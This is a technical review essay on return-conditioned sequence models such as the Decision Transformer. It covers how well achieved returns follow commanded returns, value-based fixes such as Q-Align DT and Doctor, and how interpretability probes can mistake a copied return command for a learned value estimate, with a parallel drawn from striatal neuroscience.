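Another approach is to ask what a network's features must preserve. Hyeon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations*, study robot controllers in which a high-level policy proposes a subgoal and a low-level policy moves toward it. Designers often compress the subgoal into features that they trained to predict value. The paper defines two ways in which features $Z$, computed from the state $S$ and goal $G$, can fall short:

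$$\Delta_A = I(A; G \mid S, Z) \qquad \Delta_V = I(V; G \mid S, Z)$$

$\Delta_A$ is the information that the full goal adds about the best action $A$ once the state and the features are known. $\Delta_V$ is the same quantity for the value $V$. Features are action-sufficient if $\Delta_A = 0$ and value-sufficient if $\Delta_V = 0$.

If you are on a number line and the goal is one step to the left or one step to the right, the distance to the goal is 1 in both cases. Distance is value-sufficient because it determines the value exactly, but you can't use it alone to choose which way to walk. If you know only the direction, you can choose correctly without knowing how far away the goal is.

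Hyeon and colleagues tested this in a 4 × 4 grid where an agent moves two cubes, a world small enough to compute every quantity exactly. Success followed $\Delta_A$ much more closely than $\Delta_V$. Features that kept only the signs of the displacements, not the distances, tended to succeed, while the exact value, used as a feature, could not distinguish goals that required different actions. On a harder simulated task with camera images of cubes, replacing value-trained features with action-trained ones raised the success rate from 5% to 53%.

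The paper also proves that $\Delta_A$ cannot exceed the amount by which the action loss is above its minimum. Training on actions therefore makes the features keep the information needed to choose actions. There is no such guarantee for value in general, and the sign features are a counterexample. The proof assumes that the recorded actions are optimal, which is only approximately true of real data.

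*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) studies imitation learners that only have to match an expert's return, and finds that the expert's value function can be easier to represent than its policy. An expert may choose arbitrarily between equally good actions, and copying those choices takes capacity that predicting value does not. A Decision Transformer can't avoid copying them by learning value instead, because its loss penalises every deviation from the recorded actions.

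### Why an estimate might appear anyway

These results concern whether predicting actions requires estimating value, but networks often learn things their training doesn't require. The most dependable way to make a model estimate value is to add an auxiliary loss, an extra training objective alongside action prediction. Some outcome-conditioned models are explicitly trained to predict return, and designers of other agents add value prediction because it can improve the features used for acting.

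*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) examines when learning to predict value helps an agent choose actions. Its agents have an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which predicts value. In an assembly-line example, the best actor needs only two internal states, "accept this part" and "reject it", whereas the value also depends on how many parts are left. The actor therefore doesn't need value information, which can make the network more likely to memorise individual training levels. In experiments on 16 video games, training the actor's features to predict value improved performance only when the training batches were large and diverse.

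In the same experiments, when PPO's actor and critic had separate networks, the actor's features contained 37% more information about value than the features of a shared network, even though the actor was no longer trained to predict value. Garcin and colleagues attribute this to the training data. The critic still influenced what the actor learned to do, and so which situations the agent encountered, and the observations from those situations contained more information about value. The fraction that the actor extracted hardly changed. A network's activations can therefore contain more information about value simply because its inputs do.

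A second possibility is that features useful for acting also happen to predict success. The position of a gripper relative to a bowl matters both for the next movement and for whether the task will succeed. *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) probed robot policies that had learned only to imitate actions from images and instructions. The probe's target was $0.99^k$ for successful episodes, where $k$ is the number of steps remaining, and 0 for failures. On tasks that the probe had not trained on, the best features of the policy Pi0.5 explained 55% of the variation in this target. Probes on Pi0.5 also ranked pairs of moments from the same task and timestep correctly about 92% of the time, so their predictions did not depend only on elapsed time.

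Imitation training probably didn't produce this outcome information. DINOv2 and CLIP, two general-purpose image models that have never controlled a robot, reached 51% on the same test, and a random projection reached 39%. The best features of Pi0.5 came from its vision encoder. Pi0, an earlier policy in the same line, reached only 7%, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that outcome information may disappear where a network compresses its features toward action prediction. On another benchmark, the Pi0.5 probes did worse on new tasks than a constant guess. Outcome information is often available, but a policy can imitate actions even when a linear probe can read very little of it.

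The third reason applies when the recordings come from a mixture of policies, because knowing who is acting helps predict what happens next. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) describes a model that was trained to predict the next character in records of chess games, not to estimate skill. A linear probe on its activations could still separate players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 far better than a probe on an untrained network, and the skill estimate influenced which move the model selected. Training on a mixture of experts and novices likewise encourages a Decision Transformer to estimate skill, since the two groups act differently and have different chances of reaching any given return.

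Expected return depends partly on skill, and estimating skill is perhaps the most plausible way for action prediction alone to produce part of a value estimate. But expected return also depends on the current position. A grandmaster who has just lost a queen is as skilled as before but will probably lose the game, so a probe that detects only skill will be wrong about that position.

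## How closely achieved returns follow the command

In 2021, Chen and colleagues gave the Decision Transformer a wide range of target returns and averaged the returns it achieved for each one. Target and achieved returns were highly correlated on every task. On the Atari game Pong and two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Walker, the achieved returns almost exactly matched the targets. In Seaquest, another Atari game, the model could follow some commands for returns higher than any in its training data.

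However, achieved returns can correlate highly with the commanded returns and still be far from them. A model that always earns half of what the user enters has a perfect correlation. The success in Seaquest also came at a low level of play, as the model scored 2.5 on a scale where a professional gamer scores 100.

### Later tests of the same model

Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024), in *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, measured the gap between commanded and achieved returns. Their robot recordings came from D4RL, a standard collection with several datasets per robot. The "medium" recordings come from one mediocre policy, "medium-replay" records an agent learning to reach that level, and "medium-expert" mixes mediocre and expert episodes. For each dataset, Tanaka and colleagues spaced seven commands evenly between the bottom 5% and top 5% of recorded returns. They trained three models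 and ran each 100 times per command.

On a scale where the lowest commanded return is 0 and the highest is 100, a model that ignores the command has an average error of at least 28.6, which it would get by always achieving a return of 50. The Decision Transformer's average error was 7.2 on HalfCheetah medium-replay, which fits the 2021 result. On HalfCheetah medium it was 36.9, higher than the 28.6 possible without using the command.

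Tanaka and colleagues also tracked the return-to-go input during each episode with a four-legged robot called Ant. The input fell in a nearly straight line and ended far below zero for every command, which means the robot kept earning reward at the same pace after reaching the commanded return.

Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, tested a wider range of commands, from the benchmark's minimum return to its maximum in steps of 100 points, and ran each model 30 times per command. On HalfCheetah, the achieved return hardly changed with the command. They measured error as the root mean square of the gap between target and achieved return, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100. Averaged over nine datasets, the error was 21.4 for the Decision Transformer and 9.0 for their own redesign, Q-Align DT.

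This error combines two failures, not responding to the command and being unable to achieve the score it specifies. Suppose the commands are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and the model's best score is $c$. If the model scores $c$ whatever the command, its error is $\sqrt{833 + (50-c)^2}$. If it matches every command up to $c$ and scores $c$ on higher ones, its error is $\sqrt{(100-c)^3/300}$. The table compares both errors with those Yang and Zhang measured on HalfCheetah.

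| Model and dataset | Score under a high command | Error if it ignored the command | Error if it hit every target up to that score | Measured error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer, medium-replay | 36.6 | 31.8 | 29.1 | 30.9 |
| Decision Transformer, medium | 42.6 | 29.8 | 25.1 | 29.2 |
| Decision Transformer, medium-expert | 86.8 | 46.8 | 2.8 | 19.8 |
| Q-Align DT, medium-replay | 57.1 | 29.7 | 16.2 | 17.8 |
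| Q-Align DT, medium | 65.3 | 32.7 | 11.8 | 12.4 |
| Q-Align DT, medium-expert | 98.8 | 56.7 | 0.1 | 1.2 |

On the medium data, the Decision Transformer's error is about what it would be if the command had no effect. On medium-replay, the error would be similar whether the command had no effect or the model followed it only within the range of the data, so the measurement can't distinguish the two. The good tracking that Chen and colleagues saw on this dataset may therefore still hold within that range. Most of Q-Align DT's remaining error is what one would expect from commands it cannot reach.

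If a model scores about 43 whether the user enters 20 or 90, the command is a poor forecast of the result, but the network doesn't necessarily contain a better one. A network that reproduces the typical recorded action would score about 43 without representing that number anywhere. Another network could have an accurate estimate of 43 in its activations and choose the same actions, because its training loss depends only on the actions. The two would have identical target-versus-achieved curves. Good tracking doesn't show whether the network contains a forecast either, since a model can reach a target by reproducing the actions that accompanied that label in the recordings.

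### Little attention to the return tokens

Tanaka and colleagues attribute the Decision Transformer's weak response to its architecture. In an attention layer, the state token used to predict the action takes a weighted average of information from all the tokens it can attend to. The weights add up to 1, so more weight on states and past actions leaves less for returns. In the first attention layer of the Ant model, most of the weight went to state tokens and very little to return tokens.

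Their Return-Aligned Decision Transformer processes the returns separately from the states and actions. It adds an attention step in which state and action tokens can attend only to return tokens, so the weights on returns must add up to 1. The network also rescales each state vector $s_j$ using the return-to-go from the same step, $r_j$:

$$s_j' = (1 + \gamma(r_j)) \otimes \text{LayerNorm}(s_j) + \beta(r_j)$$

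Small networks compute the scaling $\gamma$ and the shift $\beta$ from the return, and $\otimes$ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication of vectors. (This $\beta$ is not the behaviour policy.) The model transforms action vectors the same way.

On Ant medium-replay, the average error fell from 23.2 to 3.5. The extra attention step alone would have reduced it to 42% of the Decision Transformer's error, and the rescaling alone to 19%. Across all twelve robot datasets, the average error fell from 19.5 to 10.8. These results support the attention explanation better than the attention weights alone do, because a large weight need not have a large effect on the action.

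But the redesign barely helped on HalfCheetah medium, where the error fell from 36.9 to 36.3. In Yang and Zhang's wider test, the redesign's error on HalfCheetah medium-replay was 50.2, compared with 30.9 for the ordinary Decision Transformer. Making the network use the command helps little if the training data contain few examples of what that command should lead to.

### Rare returns and commands outside the data

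*Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that the achieved return commonly follows the command up to roughly the highest return in the data and then drops sharply. How reliable a model is beyond that point depends on both its architecture and the quality of its data.

Good episodes can be extremely rare even when every action they require is common. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a deterministic task with two branches. On the better branch, each good action earns 1 point and β takes it with probability 0.1, while on the worse branch it earns half a point and β takes it with probability 0.5. Earning $k$ points takes $k$ good actions on the better branch and $2k$ on the worse one, so the probabilities of earning $k$ points are roughly proportional to $0.1^k$ and $0.25^k$, respectively. Among episodes that earned 5 points, about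 98 out of 99 took the worse branch, and a model commanded to earn 5 would take it about as often.

Only a command above half the episode length favours the better branch, because the worse branch can't earn that much. In a 20-step episode, β earns more than 10 points at most once in ten billion episodes, so the command that would produce good behaviour is possible in principle but will almost never appear in the training data. Methods that learn from individual steps only need the data to include each good action often enough.

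Brandfonbrener and colleagues also trained models on random walks in an environment where a goal region gave positive rewards and a ring around it gave negative ones. Most walks that reached the goal spent more time in the ring than in the goal, so few, if any, had a positive return. The return-conditioned models never learned to earn a positive return. When the reward instead increased gradually toward the goal, they performed well on the same task.

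### When a perfectly trained model reaches its target

With unlimited data and a perfectly trained model, three conditions are enough to keep the result close to the target. Brandfonbrener and colleagues require that

- β obtains the commanded return $g$ with probability at least $\alpha$ from every starting state;
- the environment is nearly deterministic, so that at each step the probability of an unusual reward or next state is at most $\varepsilon$;
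- the program subtracts each reward from the command, as it does for a Decision Transformer.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and an episode has $H$ steps, then on average over starting states

$$g - V_g(s_1) \le \varepsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2$$

In a fully deterministic environment, $\varepsilon$ is 0 and there is no shortfall. With 10 steps, $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the shortfall is at most 1.2 out of a possible 10. If only one episode in 1,000 had the commanded return, the bound would be about 100, which would guarantee nothing because the highest possible return is 10.

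Even a little randomness in outcomes can greatly reduce the achieved return when β seldom took the right action. Suppose one action succeeds 90% of the time but makes up only 10% of the recorded episodes, while the other succeeds 10% of the time and makes up 90%. Successes with each action then make up 9% of all episodes, so a model commanded to succeed picks each action half the time. It succeeds in half its runs, although always choosing the first action would succeed in 90%. Commanding failure, the only other label in the data, lowers the success rate further.

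Paster and colleagues attribute such results to luck in the return labels, which leads a model to imitate lucky gamblers as well as good decision-makers. In their gambling task, one action always pays 1, and another either pays 1 or loses 6 with equal probability. β chooses each action equally often. Of the episodes that return 1, two-thirds come from the certain action and one-third from winning gambles. A model commanded to return 1 therefore gambles a third of the time and averages −0.17, even though the certain action would always return 1. More data doesn't help, because one-third is the correct proportion of gambles among episodes that return 1.

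Their remedy, ESPER, sorts episodes into clusters so that knowing the cluster doesn't help predict how the environment will respond to an action. It then labels each episode with its cluster's average return instead of its own. In the gambling task, certain payments keep the label 1, and all gambles get −2.5, whether they won or lost. A command of 1 then selects only the certain payment. In the earlier safe-or-gamble example, the labels would be 4 and 2, and no episode would have the label 10. With ideal clusters, each label is an expected return, so a command that matches one of the labels is also a good forecast of the return.

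In a related approach, *Dichotomy of Control* gives the policy a learned summary of the future instead of the return. Training removes information about the environment's randomness from this summary.

### Combining parts of different episodes

Some targets are achievable only by combining the start of one recorded episode with the end of another, which researchers call stitching. In an example adapted from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, every episode that starts in Room A returns 0, and those that reach Room C take a wrong turn there. Other episodes start in Room B, reach C, take the right turn and return 1. The best plan from A is to go to C and take the right turn, but no recorded episode does this. A command of 1 in Room A therefore has no support in the data, even though the episodes together show every step of the route.

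A feed-forward model whose only observation is the current room could succeed half the time if the user commanded 0 in Room A and then 1 in Room C. But the usual update rule can't make that change, because it only subtracts rewards from the command and there are none before the end. A Decision Transformer does even worse because its context includes the history, which shows that the episode started in A, and no training episode that started there took the right turn in C.

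Brandfonbrener and colleagues found the same difference in a navigation experiment with a wall between the start and the goal. The feed-forward model came close to methods that learn value functions, while the Decision Transformer failed completely. When they added recordings that left the start in a different direction, the feed-forward model failed too. Its earlier success came from following the most common recorded behaviour until it reached states where the return label was useful, rather than from the command alone.

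### Adding a trained value estimate

Learned values address the stitching problem because they can carry information from one episode to another. Temporal-difference learning, a standard way to train a value function, adjusts the value of each step toward the reward plus the estimated value of the next step. If the right turn in C has a high value because of the recordings from B, an action that leads from A to C can also have a high value.

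Yang and Zhang add a critic $Q(s,a)$, a separate network that estimates the value of an action in a state. During training, the Decision Transformer predicts one action $\hat a$ for the original command and another, $\hat a^\delta$, after a random number $\delta$ has been added to the command. If the higher command leads to the action with the lower value, the model pays a penalty equal to the difference:

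$$L_{\text{align}} = \begin{cases} |Q(s,\hat a^\delta) - Q(s,\hat a)| & \text{if } \delta\,\big(Q(s,\hat a^\delta) - Q(s,\hat a)\big) < 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

For instance, if a command of 40 produces an action worth 45 and a command of 50 produces one worth 43, the penalty is 2. The loss only penalizes actions that are in the wrong order, so a command of 50 doesn't have to produce an action worth 50. The model still learns the scale of the commands by imitating recorded actions with their return labels.

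The critic estimates an action's conditioned value under a raised command, assuming that the policy continues under a command higher than the original by a fixed amount. Yang and Zhang prove, under idealised assumptions, that the estimate stays close to the behaviour value with no increase and approaches the best value achievable with actions in the data when the increase is large enough.

Using a critic only to push actions toward higher values makes tracking worse. Two earlier methods of this kind, QT and QCS, scored higher than the Decision Transformer, but their average tracking errors were 34.2 and 32.8, compared with 21.4 for the Decision Transformer. Both methods tend toward high returns whatever the command.

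Q-Align DT had the lowest error on seven of the nine datasets. Its commands also transferred to a task where HalfCheetah must run at a specified speed. Its average return on that task was −142, compared with −765 for the Decision Transformer. Yang and Zhang still had to find out by experiment which command produced which speed. They first tried 40 values near each end of the speed range, then interpolated between the best ones.

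Doctor, a system described by Pei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) in *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making*, uses value estimates to choose actions at run time. It generates candidate actions from several commands close to the user's, estimates the value of each action, and takes the one whose estimate is closest to the original command. If the user enters 50 and the candidates have estimated values of 42, 49 and 61, Doctor takes the action estimated at 49. If all the estimates are below the command, it takes the action with the highest estimate.

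Pei and colleagues prove that the gap between the command and the chosen action's true value is at most $\rho + 2\epsilon$, where $\rho$ is the gap for the best candidate action and $\epsilon$ is the largest error in the value estimates. More candidates can reduce $\rho$, but they don't make the value estimates more accurate. The guarantee covers one decision at a time, so it does not bound the error in the return of a whole episode.

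Pei and colleagues removed the best episodes from the Hopper and Walker medium-replay data, then commanded returns both inside and outside the remaining range. Doctor's returns were closer to the commanded values than the Decision Transformer's. On the medium datasets, switching off the value check raised the error from 16.2 to 26.2 for HalfCheetah, from 10.4 to 12.9 for Hopper and from 12.0 to 28.6 for Walker. Doctor also scored 279 in total on three maze tasks that require stitching, against 78 for the Decision Transformer. But low targets could still be hard to match. In an illustration with single runs through a maze, commands of 10, 40 and 80 produced returns of 37.8, 46.9 and 80.2.

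Q-Align DT estimates value in a separate critic, so its success doesn't show that the network choosing the actions contains a value estimate. Doctor computes its estimate from the same transformer activations it uses to generate actions, but it learned that estimate with a value objective.

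## How a probe can mistake the command for an estimate

Suppose a researcher trains a linear probe to predict future return from the activations of a standard Decision Transformer, and the probe is almost perfect. It would score this well whether the network forecasts its own results or only carries its input forward.

### Reading the input back

The obvious data for such a probe are the recorded episodes, because their future returns are known. In those episodes, the number at the return token and the number the probe has to predict are the same, namely the sum of rewards from step $t$ to the end. In the Decision Transformer of Chen and colleagues, the embedding of that token before normalisation is

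$$x_t = \hat R_t\, w + b + p_t$$

where $w$ and $b$ are the learned vectors of the linear layer and $p_t$ is the timestep embedding. At any given timestep, $b + p_t$ is the same in every episode. A probe with the weights $u = w / \|w\|^2$ therefore recovers the return exactly:

$$u^\top x_t - u^\top (b + p_t) = \hat R_t$$

The probe would output 8, 6, 7 and 4 for the warehouse robot before the first layer has computed anything. Normalisation then divides each vector by an amount that depends on the return, so the vector no longer varies linearly with the return. The ratio of two suitable weighted sums of the vector's entries still gives the return.

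None of this requires training, since almost any random $w$ would work. The residual stream and attention can also carry the copied command to later layers and to the state token, so a high probe score there is no better evidence of an estimate.

In a random environment, a perfect score is a sign of copying. The returns in the safe-or-gamble example (4, 10 and 0) have a variance of 9. Before the agent acts, the best forecast is always 3, which explains none of that variance. Someone who knew the action could forecast 4 or 2, which would explain one ninth of it. A probe that explains all of it must have access to the label, because nobody can know a gamble's outcome in advance. In a deterministic environment, a perfect score is not a sign of copying, because a real forecast could also be perfect.

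### Live runs

It might seem enough to test the probe on live runs, where the command can be wrong. Let $C_t$ be the remaining command, which is the return-to-go input, and $F_t$ the return that the run will actually go on to collect:

$$C_t = g - \sum_{i<t} r_i \qquad F_t = \sum_{i \ge t} r_i$$

Subtracting one from the other gives

$$C_t - F_t = g - \sum_i r_i = g - R_{\text{run}}$$

The right-hand side doesn't depend on $t$, so the gap stays the same throughout the episode. With a target of 10 and rewards of 1, 1 and 2:

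| | Start | After step 1 | After step 2 | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining command | 10 | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| True remaining return | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Gap | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The run missed its target by 6 points, yet the two sequences correlate perfectly. A probe that copies the command will therefore look like an excellent forecaster when scored by correlation. The average error would show the copying here, but less clearly for a model that nearly hits its targets. If the run had returned 9.8, the error would have been only 0.2.

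Pooling several runs weakens the correlation without removing it. Suppose a second run has the same target and rewards of 3, 2 and 3. Its commands are 10, 7, 5 and 2, and its true remaining returns are 8, 5, 3 and 0. Across both runs, the correlation is still 0.69. But both runs start with a command of 10, so the starting command can't be used to predict that one will return 4 and the other 8.

The problem is worst in tasks with steady rewards, such as robot locomotion. In Tanaka and colleagues' tests with the Ant robot, the return-to-go input fell in a nearly straight line, and the true remaining return must have fallen in parallel with it. If all the reward arrives at the end, as in the gamble, the remaining command stays constant during the episode, so this correlation doesn't arise.

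### Probes that compute the answer

A copy of the command is a poor substitute for the conditioned value in the safe-or-gamble example. The conditioned value is 2 under command 0, 4 under command 4 and 2 under command 10, and the best straight line through these three points explains about 1% of the variation. However, a probe doesn't have to be linear. A small neural network with two hidden units can compute

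$$\hat V(g) = 2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\max(0, g) - \tfrac{5}{6}\max(0, g - 4)$$

which is correct for all three commands. More generally, once a model's weights are fixed, its conditioned value depends only on the situation and the command. If the activations reveal both, a flexible enough probe with enough data can work out the value itself, whether or not the network ever did.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to detect probes that memorise their labels. In their part-of-speech tagging task, a probe received the vector that the language model ELMo produced for a word and predicted whether the word was a noun, a verb and so on. For the control task, they gave each distinct word one of 45 tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word occurred. The language model can't have learned these arbitrary tags, so a probe that gets them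 right must have memorised them. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

| Probe | Accuracy on real tags | Accuracy on random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe scored 0.1 points higher than the linear one on the real tags and 21.6 points higher on the random tags, so its high accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, was the most popular way to restrain a probe, but it slightly reduced the large probe's selectivity, to 4.1.

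For a Decision Transformer, the equivalent control would assign a random value to each combination of state and command. A probe that could learn those values could also learn the true ones without help from the network. But this control would not detect a probe that only copies the command. A linear probe that reads the command off a single direction would still be highly selective, because it can do so easily but would struggle to memorise random values.

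Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to the reasoning behind control tasks. Processing an input can't add information about anything, so for activations $h$ computed from the state and the command,

$$I(V; h) \le I(V; s, g)$$

If different inputs always lead to different activations, every layer contains exactly as much information about the value as the raw input does, even in an untrained network. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that there is no real difference between a probe that learns the task and one that finds the answer in the activations. They recommend using the most accurate probe available and see no reason to penalise a probe for being good at memorising.

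It is also unclear what control tasks measure. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that achieved 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective in the comparison, although the paper's other results suggested otherwise. The paper therefore questions the assumption that success on random tags is due to the probe alone. Hewitt and Liang's own results suggest that the activations matter too. Probes on ELMo's second layer were slightly less accurate than probes on its first (96.6% against 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because a word is harder to identify from its second-layer vector.

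Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, answer Pimentel and colleagues with the example of an encrypted document. It contains the same information about its topic as the readable version, but someone without the key can use only the readable version. They propose measuring what a limited family of probes, such as linear ones, can extract beyond what it can extract from a baseline. This seems the right approach for a Decision Transformer too. The state and the command always determine the conditioned value, so the test should be whether the network has turned them into a form that makes the value easier to read. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as the check on a probe's accuracy.

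### Time, past rewards and skill

A probe can also predict return from variables that are only correlated with it, such as the timestep, which every token in a Decision Transformer contains. A robot that earns 1 point per step for 100 steps has $101 - t$ points left to earn at step $t$. Even if the robot's points per step vary between episodes with a standard deviation of 20%, a probe that uses only the timestep explains about 86% of the variation in future return.

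Past rewards can account for most of the rest. The differences between successive return tokens show the robot's pace, and multiplying that pace by the number of steps left gives a good forecast as long as nothing changes. If the robot breaks its gripper at step 50, the timestep and past rewards are the same as in an undamaged run, so this forecast is also the same, but an estimate of expected return would have to fall.

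When the recordings mix several policies, a probe can also use the apparent skill of the acting policy as a shortcut. Suppose half the episodes come from a policy that averages 90 points and half from one that averages 40, each with a standard deviation of 5. A probe that only recognises which policy is acting explains 96% of the variation in episode returns. But at run time the model itself is acting, and it may move like the better policy yet earn much less.

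Researchers can adapt control tasks to shortcuts of this kind. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a language model's written reasoning would recover the answer. Earlier positions in the reasoning succeeded more often than later ones, so a probe could do well by recognising the position alone. One control therefore gave all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the shuffled control, so they had evidently detected something besides position. The average margin was about 0.28 in a Llama model and 0.26 in a Qwen model, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. A probe for return would need the same control, with labels shuffled among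 moments with equal time left.

### Mistaking an estimate for the command

Hiding the return tokens can produce the opposite error. Suppose a researcher blocks them and then trains a probe on the state tokens to predict the "target", which in recorded episodes means the return label. The prediction with the smallest average squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}_\beta[R \mid s] = V^\beta(s)$$

which is the behaviour value. In the version of the gamble with two rooms, it is 3 at the start, 10 in the Win room and 0 in the Lose room. If the probe outputs 10 in the Win room, the researcher may conclude that the network has somehow retained a command of 10, when the probe has only picked up what the room is worth. With several steps of history in the context, the probe can use past states and actions as well.

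The researcher also has to hide every return token in the context. If only the latest one is hidden, the network can recover it by subtracting the last reward from the previous return token (8 − 2 = 6 for the warehouse robot), provided that the state and action reveal the reward.

*Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) trained a six-layer transformer on records of goal-directed behaviour in a grid world. The records didn't state which subgoal the agent was pursuing at any moment, but linear probes could predict it from the residual stream. The network received no command that the probes could have read, so they must have relied on what it had inferred from the agent's behaviour. While the network processes a recording, that inference concerns the recorded agent. It might also guide the network's own actions when it is in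 control, but a probe can't establish that.

### A precedent in neuroscience

Neuroscientists have had a similar dispute about the striatum, a region deep in the brain that is involved in learning from rewards. Several prominent studies had reported that 10–40% of its neurons represent the value of a particular action. In a typical experiment, an animal chooses repeatedly between two actions whose reward probabilities change from one block of trials to the next. The researchers can't observe the values that the animal assigns to the actions, so they estimate them from its past choices and rewards. After each trial, they update the value of the chosen action:

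$$Q(t+1) = Q(t) + \alpha\,(R(t) - Q(t))$$

Here $R(t)$ is the reward and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. They then count a neuron as an action-value neuron if its activity has a statistically significant relationship with exactly one of the action values.

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, applied this analysis first to simulated neurons that did encode an action value and then to others that could not have represented the values in question:

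| Neurons | Share classified as action-value neurons |
|---|---|
| Simulated, encoding an action value | 42% |
| Simulated, drifting at random | 42% |
| Motor cortex of a monkey doing an unrelated task | 36% |
| Auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats | 23% |
| Basal ganglia of rats, paired with values from simulated sessions | 43% |
| Simulated, encoding only the probability of a choice | 38% |

The analysis found as many action-value neurons among those that drifted at random as among those that really encoded a value. By chance, it should have found just under 10% among the randomly drifting neurons. Estimated values and firing rates both change slowly, so neighbouring trials resemble each other, but the statistical test treats each trial as independent evidence. Doubling the number of blocks didn't help. In a Decision Transformer, the return-to-go input and many activations also change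 gradually during an episode, so counting every timestep as a separate observation in a probe study will also overstate the evidence.

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein then compared each neuron's relationship to the values from its own session with its relationship to values from other sessions. In earlier recordings from the basal ganglia, which include the striatum, this reduced the share of neurons classified as action-value neurons from 32% to 3.6%. The stricter test also detected fewer of the simulated action-value neurons, 29% instead of 42%. They concluded that the evidence for action values in the striatum was inadequate, not that the striatum doesn't represent them.

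The last row of the table shows a separate problem. The simulated animal learned by adjusting a single number that set its probability of choosing each action, and it never computed a value. That probability is correlated with both estimated values, but the neurons are noisy, so often only one correlation reached significance. The standard analysis then treated the other as absent. Including the animal's actual choice in the analysis only reduced the error from 38% to 36%.

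A probe of an outcome-conditioned model can lead to the same mistake, because the model has to compute action probabilities. In the safe-or-gamble example, a model that gambles with probability $p$ has a conditioned value of $4 - 2p$. A linear probe that finds $p$ therefore also predicts the conditioned value perfectly, even if the network never estimated it. The probe would fail if the stakes varied, because the same $p$ could correspond to very different values.

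Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021) gave the most direct reply in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, where they reanalysed their own recordings from rats and monkeys. They used four tests designed to allow for slow drift, each of which gave about 5% false positives on simulated neurons. With three of the tests, they found significant action-value signals in every rat brain region they examined except the dorsolateral striatum. With the fourth, Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein's comparison between sessions, they found fewer action-value neurons, but still more than chance in several regions, including parts of the striatum. They argue that this test was too strict for their data because the better option switched sides at the start of every block, so the values in different sessions tended to rise and fall together or in opposition.

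Shin and colleagues were less successful at separating values from choice probabilities. They used the difference between the two action values as a stand-in for choice probability and the sum as a measure of how good the overall situation was. Many neurons responded to a mixture of these quantities. In the public reviews, the journal's reviewers found the first version convincing about drift but broadly doubted that anyone could separate policies from values. One pointed out that the two values, their sum and their difference are linearly dependent, so it is formally impossible to tell whether a neuron represents one of them or a combination of the others. The same is true of a Decision Transformer's original command, past rewards and remaining command, because any two of them determine the third.

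Safeguards against drift have since become common. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* tests some of its results against artificial sessions, and *Dorsal prefrontal cortex drives perseverative behavior in mice* uses the comparison between sessions. *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations* (Pan-Vazquez, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2025) used a test that preserves slow changes in the data and found that 20.2% of neurons in the mouse striatum encoded action values. Drift is therefore unlikely to explain all such findings. But when Pan-Vazquez and colleagues fitted the animals' choices with models that learn values and models that learn only a policy, both kinds fitted about equally well and produced similar estimates from trial to trial. For convenience, the researchers took their values from the model with the numerically best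 fit.

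## Experiments that separate the command from the estimate

Researchers can distinguish a copied command from an internal estimate only when the two disagree. They never disagree in recorded episodes, because the return label is always correct. An experimenter can create disagreements by starting the model in several states, giving it several commands in each, and measuring the return it achieves.

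### Crossing commands with starting states

Suppose the warehouse robot starts each episode in a small room with 4 parcels or a large room with 8. Each parcel it collects before time runs out earns 1 point. The action is a driving speed, and driving faster collects more parcels. A Decision Transformer controls the robot and collects as many parcels as the user commands, or empties the room if there are too few. Its conditioned value is therefore the smaller of the command and the number of parcels:

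| | Command 2 | Command 6 | Command 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small room (4 parcels) | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Large room (8 parcels) | 2 | 6 | 8 |

Across these six cells, the command and the conditioned value still have a correlation of 0.77. The best straight-line prediction from the command, $1.33 + 0.5g$, explains 59% of the variance, so a probe that reads only the command would look moderately successful. Comparing pairs of cells is more informative than this overall score:

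| Change | Copy of the command | Behaviour value | Conditioned value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small room to large room, command 6 | no change | rises | rises from 4 to 6 |
| Command 6 to command 10, small room | rises by 4 | no change | no change |
| Command 6 to command 10, large room | rises by 4 | no change | rises from 6 to 8 |

The first two rows separate a copy from an estimate. When both rooms get the command 6, the command is the same but the value differs. When the small room gets 6 and then 10, the command differs but the value is the same. The third row is needed to tell the conditioned value from the behaviour value, which depends on the room but not on the command. (It rises in the first row if the recorded robots collected more parcels in large rooms.)

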